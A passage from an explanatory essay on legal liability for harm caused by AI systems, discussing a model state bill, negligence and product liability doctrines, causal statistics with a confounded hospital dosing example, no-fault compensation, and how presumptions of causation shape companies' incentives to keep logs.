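The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for states to adopt. The bill would treat general-purpose models capable of serious harm as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer that blames someone else's changes to the model would have to prove that those changes caused the harm and that it could not reasonably have foreseen their effect on the model. Routine fine-tuning would not count as such a change, so the base-model developer in the dosing case would find it hard to blame the harm on the 200 faulty orders. It might do better to argue that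 the dosing model falls under the bill's exclusion for models built and used only for a single well-defined task.

The bill would not presume causation. Companies throughout the supply chain could be jointly and severally liable, but each only to the extent that its conduct was a proximate cause. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for at least six years. If these were missing, a court could draw an inference against the developer, but only about whether the model was defective.

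### Should the law require less proof of causation?

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general models behind products like the dosing model. Negligence is flexible enough for a technology with many uses, and it can take account of a model's benefits to people other than its developer. Ramakrishnan would add a malfunction doctrine, which would let a jury hear a claim without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people may expect. A tenfold overdose would probably qualify. The doctrine would make breach easier to prove, but the patient would still have to prove causation by showing that careful training would have prevented the unit error, which is very hard if the training data are gone.

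The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey favours combining product liability with regulation, as the United States does for medical devices, where lawsuits can reveal information that regulators then use. This approach would suit a dosing system well. Ramakrishnan objects that product liability is less suitable when a developer releases a model's weights openly or uses the model only inside the company. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem with internal use, because it mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

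Better statistics might reduce the need for presumptions. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, argues that software using causal diagrams could learn about causes from ordinary records, without a controlled experiment. This would be most useful when a company has destroyed the old model and only hospital records remain. Suppose patients on the old version suffered 29.5 injuries per 10,000 orders, and patients on the new version suffered 12. The relative risk is about 2.5, which passes the doubling test. But if 70 per cent of the old version's orders came from intensive care, compared with 20 per cent of the new version's, the whole difference could come from the wards:

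| Ward | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 40 per 10,000 | 40 per 10,000 |
| Other wards | 5 per 10,000 | 5 per 10,000 |
| All orders | 29.5 per 10,000 | 12 per 10,000 |

A causal diagram would show that the expert should compare patients in the same kind of ward. Wagner accepts that people have to design these diagrams and can get them wrong. Wagner also expects them to help mainly in showing what a product tends to cause, not what caused one person's injury, and the patient needs to show both.

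Other scholars would remove the need to identify the faulty component. In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that manufacturers of highly automated cars pay for all bodily injuries arising from the cars' operation, whether or not a car was defective. Under a similar scheme for hospital AI, the patient would receive compensation without needing anyone's logs. That is a strong argument for such a scheme when several companies' products work together and each company blames the others.

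A scheme like this would still have to decide whether the AI system, and not the patient's illness, caused the injury. That is easy after a tenfold overdose but could be very hard after a slightly wrong dose. Someone would also have to divide the cost among the companies. If every supplier paid the same, each would gain little from being careful. Charging them according to risk would require much of the same evidence about which components fail. The EU directive lets member states set up a more limited scheme for victims who can't recover compensation because nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

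### Would presumptions lead to better logs?

A presumption should encourage logging if a company without logs has no other way to rebut it. Whether it does so depends on how easily the presumption arises. Suppose 100 patients suffer overdoses after a checking agent stays silent, and nobody can tell without its logs whether the agent failed or the orchestrator lost the alert. If the logs always reveal the truth, and courts otherwise rely on the general failure rates, the supplier would be liable in this many cases:

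| Cases in which the agent really failed | Supplier keeps logs | No logs, court presumes causation only if likely | No logs, court always presumes causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 of 100 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The rule in the third column is close to the directive's rule on excessive difficulty, if "likely" means more than 50 per cent. It gives the first supplier a good reason to keep logs, because they would clear it in 30 cases. The second supplier is better off without logs, because they would only help the 30 patients its agent harmed. Always presuming causation would give both suppliers a reason to keep logs, but it would be harsh on a supplier that lost them through no fault of its own.

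The second supplier might still keep logs to fix bugs, satisfy customers or defend itself when the assembler tries to recover money from it. But disclosure rules give companies another reason to write less down. Reed Smith warns that the directive may expose communications with in-house lawyers, which are not privileged in many member states. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, so wants regulators or independent experts to make sure they do.

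A separate duty to keep logs would deal with the second supplier more directly. The directive already supports one form of this duty by making courts presume a defect if a product lacks a legally required logging function. However, the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk AI have not yet started. They also set a minimum retention period of only six months, whereas an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A supplier could therefore build in the required logging but delete the records after six months, leaving the patient without them.
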